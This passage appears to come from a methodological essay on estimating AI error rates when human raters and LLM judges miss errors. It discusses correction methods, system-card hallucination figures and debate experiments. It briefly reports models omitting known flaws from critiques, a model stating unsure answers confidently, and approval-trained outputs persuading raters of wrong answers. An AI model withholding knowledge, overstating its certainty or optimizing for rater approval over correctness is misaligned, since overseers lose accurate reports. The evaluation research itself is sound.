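estimate = experts' rate on the audit + w × (judge's rate on the whole set − judge's rate on the audit)

The estimate is 9 + (12 − 13) = 8% with w = 1 and the experts' 9% with w = 0. The method chooses w to minimize the estimate's variance, so a judge that is no better than guessing gets a weight near zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes about which of two models gave the better answer, treating a tenth of the votes as known. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen. But a tenth of the votes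 is 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, apparently added no precision. Both agreed poorly with people, and estimating the weight PPI++ gives to the judge's ratings from so few labels adds error.

Labels from an LLM judge often save less human work than one would expect. Choi and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with simply having people check a random sample of answers. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even assuming the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample. Because GPT-5.5 was usually correct, a judge could have high accuracy without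 being good at spotting the wrong answers.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make better use of a small audit by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while limiting the error rates to a range that the audit makes plausible. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gain was largest when labels were scarcest, but it comes in exchange for some bias.

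Prediction-powered inference fails if the audited summaries are not typical of the rest. Suppose researchers take their correction from a test set in which half the summaries are flawed. A rater with sensitivity 0.58 and specificity 0.95 flags 31.5% of that set, which is 18.5 points too few. If the same rater flags 8% of a new set, adding 18.5 points gives 26.5%, but the true rate is 5.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues emphasize, if the rater is as accurate on the new set as on the old one. Human raters may not be, because people tend to miss more when targets are rare. Drawing the audit at random from the summaries under study avoids both problems. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also require researchers to choose the audit items without regard to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human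 Feedback* (2026) tries to relax this condition.

### When the careful labels are wrong too

Nearly all of this work treats the careful human labels as the truth, so the corrected rate is an estimate of what the careful panel would have found if it had checked everything. Feng and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation for subjective tasks such as judging safety, where people disagree.

In the audit of 1,000 summaries, the panel's findings implied 57 errors. If the rater had accepted another 15 errors that the panel would also have missed, the true error rate would be 7.2% instead of 5.7%, and the rater's sensitivity would be 46% instead of 58%. A larger audit by the same panel would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

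Mistakes that the rater and the panel make separately affect the estimate differently from mistakes they share. Suppose the panel wrongly rejects 1% of good summaries. In a random audit of a model with a true error rate of 2%, about a third of the errors the panel reports will be false. Prediction-powered inference would then move the estimate towards 3%, however many cheap labels it used. Planted errors can test the panel as well as the raters.

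## Deciding how far to trust a human-evaluated safety result

Four common kinds of safety result depend on human verdicts: the error rates that developers publish, experiments on critique and debate, tests of LLM judges, and training on people's preferences. Errors that judges miss can distort all four, but not always in the same direction.

Developers publish error rates in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Errors that judges miss lower these rates, but when errors are rare, false alarms can raise the rates by more.

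Experiments on critique and debate measure judges' mistakes against reference labels, so errors in those labels can distort the results. If a critique helps a rater find a real error that the reference missed, the experiment records a false alarm and the critique looks less useful than it is. Counting the flaws that raters report, as Saunders and colleagues did, can make critiques look too useful, because it doesn't measure false alarms. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, so a rater shouldn't take a short critique as evidence that little is wrong.

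When researchers test LLM judges against human labels, errors that the human raters missed can make a lenient judge score higher than an accurate one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error and the raters caught 60. A perfect judge flags all 100 and appears to raise 40 false alarms, while a judge that misses the same 40 errors as the raters gets a perfect score. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring judge will underestimate error rates in every later test that uses it.

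Training on people's approval can make outputs more convincing without making them more correct. If similar raters later test the model, the measured error rate will fall faster than the true one.

### Eight checks

1. Definition: did the judges assess faithfulness, factuality or sufficiency, and what did they do with minor errors and borderline cases?
2. Unit: does the rate refer to claims, sentences or whole outputs? If it refers to whole outputs, compare their lengths.
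3. Judges: how many people were there, what did they know about the subject, how long did they have, and what could they look up? If a language model did the grading, ask the same about the people who validated it.
4. Known misses: did anyone test the judges on planted errors or on errors from an earlier study? If not, a sensitivity of about 60%, like that of the freelancers who checked story summaries, is a more cautious assumption than 100%.
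5. Base rate: what share of the items contained an error, and how did the researchers choose the items? Ask this separately about the items used to validate a grader.
6. Agreement by class: how often did two judges flag the same item, as opposed to accepting the same item?
7. Reference: who made the labels treated as the truth, had they seen a model's answer, and did they recheck everything or only the disagreements?
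8. Difference: is the claimed gap larger than chance could produce? Then work out how much worse the judges would have to be at finding one system's errors for the gap to disappear.

An error rate has no clear meaning without a definition of an error and a unit. If both are clear but the information about the judges is missing, a large difference between two systems may still be believable, even though the individual error rates are not.

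### A system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two models with their predecessors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access looked for factual errors in the responses, and people independently judged claims it extracted. The published rates therefore come from the language model, and the human judgments are used to validate it. The table uses figures from OpenAI's chart, and its last column is calculated from the number of correct claims per response.

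| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.5 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 7.8 |

The definition and the unit are fairly clear. A claim is wrong if it contains a minor or major factual error, and a response is wrong if it contains at least one major error. But the section on hallucinations has no rule for telling major errors from minor ones. The new models also made about 15% fewer claims per response than their predecessors, which by itself lowers the share of responses with an error.

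That section describes the judges only as "humans". It omits how many there were, what expertise they had, how much time they had and whether they could search the web.

OpenAI discloses more about what its human judges missed. The judges and the grader agreed on 75% of claims, and in a manual inspection of the disagreements, the grader tended to identify more real errors than the judges did. OpenAI took this as a reason to trust the grader. But inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both missed. The judges also couldn't catch a false statement that the grader hadn't extracted as a claim, because they judged only the extracted claims.

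The base rate in this check is missing, and the 75% agreement is hard to square with the published error rates. If the grader flagged 13% of the claims, as it did for o3 and GPT-4o, and people flagged no more than that, they would have had to flag almost entirely different claims to disagree on 25%. Perhaps the check used claims with a higher share of errors, or people flagged many correct claims, or they could answer "unsure". Each possibility has different implications for the grader's accuracy. Agreement by class would help distinguish them, but the section gives only the overall figure.

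The human reference is also weak, because OpenAI doesn't state who inspected the disagreements or whether they knew which verdict was the grader's. In a second test, on prompts from two public benchmarks, o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's. OpenAI reports a more than fivefold difference between the two models, but the true gap is larger if o3 misses its own mistakes more often than GPT-5's.

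The size of the differences also matters. Suppose gpt-5-thinking and o3 made errors equally often, and the grader raised no false alarms. If the grader caught 90% of o3's wrong claims, it would have to catch only 32% of gpt-5-thinking's to produce the published rates. Under the same assumptions, a grader that caught 90% of GPT-4o's wrong claims would have to catch 67% of gpt-5-main's. The section doesn't give the number of claims either. If the claims were independent, the difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3 would need about 90 claims per model to be statistically significant, and the difference between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o would need about 700.

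Readers can therefore reasonably believe that gpt-5-thinking made fewer factual errors than o3. The evidence that gpt-5-main improved on GPT-4o is weaker, and none of the four error rates is a reliable estimate of the true rate.

### Later cards disclose less

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) again describes an LLM grader with web access, but reports no human check of the grader's verdicts. The same section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't describe the grader, report a human check, or give the number of conversations tested.

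The Astra test uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI rightly warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can also bias the comparison between models, because an older model that failed on a conversation will tend to fail on it again. A new model with the same overall error rate but different weaknesses would therefore look better. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few subtle ones.

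A published difference between models can depend heavily on the test set-up, as the hallucination rates in the launch announcement for Astra show. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and had restored the original figures by the next day. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the changed ones. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up. A change of that size can halve or double a rate of 4%, though it would matter little for a rate of 50%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of this test, not even the number of items.

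### A debate experiment

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about pairs of statements, one true and one false, on subjects such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, people chose which statement they believed.

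In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the two statements, whether true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. Two more groups read debates and then discussed them, either with other people or with AI systems. The table shows the answers they gave before the discussion. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the true statement | Switched to the false statement |
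|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

Errors are defined in terms of factuality, and each judgment is a choice between two statements. This is easier than checking a summary, because the judges know that exactly one statement is false and will be right half the time if they guess.

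Carro and colleagues describe the judges well. They were paid participants from the Prolific platform who spoke English as a first language, had no special knowledge of the subjects and had to answer without looking anything up. About 690 people took part across all the experiments, and 507 responses remained after exclusions. The researchers excluded some responses because participants failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and others at random to balance the number of people who began with true and false general beliefs about a subject.

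Judges were wrong more often when they began with a false general belief. In the main debate condition, these judges chose the true statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards, so more than half still chose the false one. Judges who began with a true general belief improved from 62% to 70%.

Every pair contains one false statement, so the base rate is fixed and the experiment can't show how debate would work if most answers were already correct. Agreement by class also doesn't apply in the usual way, because a judge who accepts the false statement also rejects the true one. The main results give accuracy, not how often two judges of the same debate agreed.

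The researchers wrote the reference statements themselves, using sources such as NASA, and no subject experts verified them. One of the "true" statements is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The ban applied only to flights over land, and Concorde flew to New York for decades, so a rater who checked that statement alone might reject it as too broad. The label still holds here because the competing statement is that the country concluded supersonic passenger flight was not viable. If some of the other labels are wrong, they probably make debate look less helpful than it is. If 5% of labels were wrong, and the errors were independent of how people judge, the measured gain would be 10% smaller than the true gain. But debate could look more helpful than it is if the debaters shared the researchers' mistakes and persuaded judges of them.

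Carro and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement of 16.3 percentage points (p = 0.028). But these judges started well below 50%, and their final accuracy has a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Across all three groups, the 324 people who read a debate and then judged the same pair of statements improved from 48.5% to 58.6% accuracy. After the debate, 58 of them switched to the true statement and 25 switched to the false one. This is good evidence that debate helped, though by about 10 points rather than 16.

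Debate's advantage over a single adviser (consultancy) is less certain. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. The two groups also began ten points apart, so comparing their improvements is not entirely fair.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, provide stronger evidence on that question. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Each condition had 448 sessions, though these were not fully independent because each judge assessed several claims. Among judges sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, debate's advantage was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

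Neither experiment shows that debate would help people find a wrong date in a summary. A gain for human judges also may not carry over to LLM judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the debates to language models, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, but most of the others showed no significant improvement and some got worse.

### When rater errors cancel

Using the same raters to judge two models only partly cancels out the raters' mistakes. If they are equally good at judging both models, the better one will still tend to come out ahead, but the gap will look smaller than it is. For example, if raters catch 58% of flawed summaries and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, a true gap of ten percentage points in the share of flawed summaries would appear as 5.3 points.

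Relative improvements are less robust, because false alarms inflate the lower rate proportionally more. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's rate of wrong claims is 65% lower than o3's. If the grader missed no errors but wrongly flagged 3% of correct claims, the true rates would be about 1.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 10% for o3, a reduction of 85%.

Raters' mistakes don't cancel out in a comparison of two models if one model's errors are harder to notice than the other's, and the ranking can then reverse. This is a particular risk when researchers compare a model before and after training on human approval, because Wen and colleagues found that such training can lead raters to approve more wrong answers. The mistakes also don't cancel out if raters can tell which model wrote an answer and expect one of them to be better. To check whether they cancel out, researchers can plant the same kinds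 of error in both models' outputs and audit a random sample of the answers that raters accepted from each.

### Is checking a summary an easy case?

Raters checking a summary can consult the source. If two of them disagree about whether the buses return to the Aldry bridge in June, they can settle it by rereading one sentence. Raters judging whether an answer is harmful have no such document, and may disagree about what the user intended, how likely harm is and how much risk is acceptable. On this view, checking summaries is the easier task, so if raters still miss two in five flawed summaries, we should expect them to do worse at judging harm.

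However, harmful content can be easier to recognise than a subtle misstatement. A rater can spot a graphic description of an injury at a glance, but would notice the bus error only by comparing the summary with the source. Harm also isn't always confined to one detail of an otherwise good answer, because the whole response may be about something the rules forbid.

Both arguments hold for some kinds of harm. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation. As with the bus error, a rater has to connect several statements, but here there is no source to confirm the conclusion. Written rules help, but a rater still has to recognise violence and know which rule applies to it. OpenAI's rule on gore, for example, covers gratuitously graphic content but not violent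 role-play. Reviewers also have to judge severity. When gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on one category of sexual content, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the outputs and decided that they broke the rules but were of low severity.

Agreement figures would show whether people judge harm more consistently than facts, but developers don't always publish them. In OpenAI's test for harmful gender stereotypes, GPT-4o rates the responses. The GPT-5.5 Instant card describes GPT-4o's ratings as "consistent with human ratings" but gives no number to compare with the 75% agreement on factual claims in the GPT-5 card. Even a high percentage could mean little if few of the responses contained a harmful stereotype.

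For now, raters' measured sensitivity to factual errors is a poor guide to how well they would detect harm, which could be better or worse. Researchers have to test harm detection separately, ideally with both obvious harms and harms that depend on context.

### Confident wording

A confident tone can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and the debate experiments provide indirect evidence of this. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy fell slightly. In the debate condition, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, even though accuracy improved.

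In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who consulted a single adviser ("consultancy") finally agreed with it in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were correct. On the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes and is better when lower, judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

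These advisers gave arguments and answered questions, so their tone can't account for the whole effect. Jain and colleagues came closer to testing confidence itself. They found that raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker that displayed its verdict and confidence, but it showed confidence as a number, not through its wording. A direct test would give raters the same true and false claims in confident and tentative wording. If raters accept more of the false claims when the wording is confident, tone lowers their sensitivity to errors. If they reject more of the true claims when the wording is tentative, expressing doubt lowers a model's approval.

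A model's tone can also misrepresent how sure it is. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A rater who sees only the answer can't detect this and may treat the tone as evidence.

Researchers can limit the effect of tone by rewriting every claim in the same neutral tone before raters judge whether it is true. However, changing "will return in June" to "may return in June" would remove an overstatement that raters are supposed to find. Researchers should therefore show raters the original wording afterward and ask separately whether it is more certain than the evidence allows.
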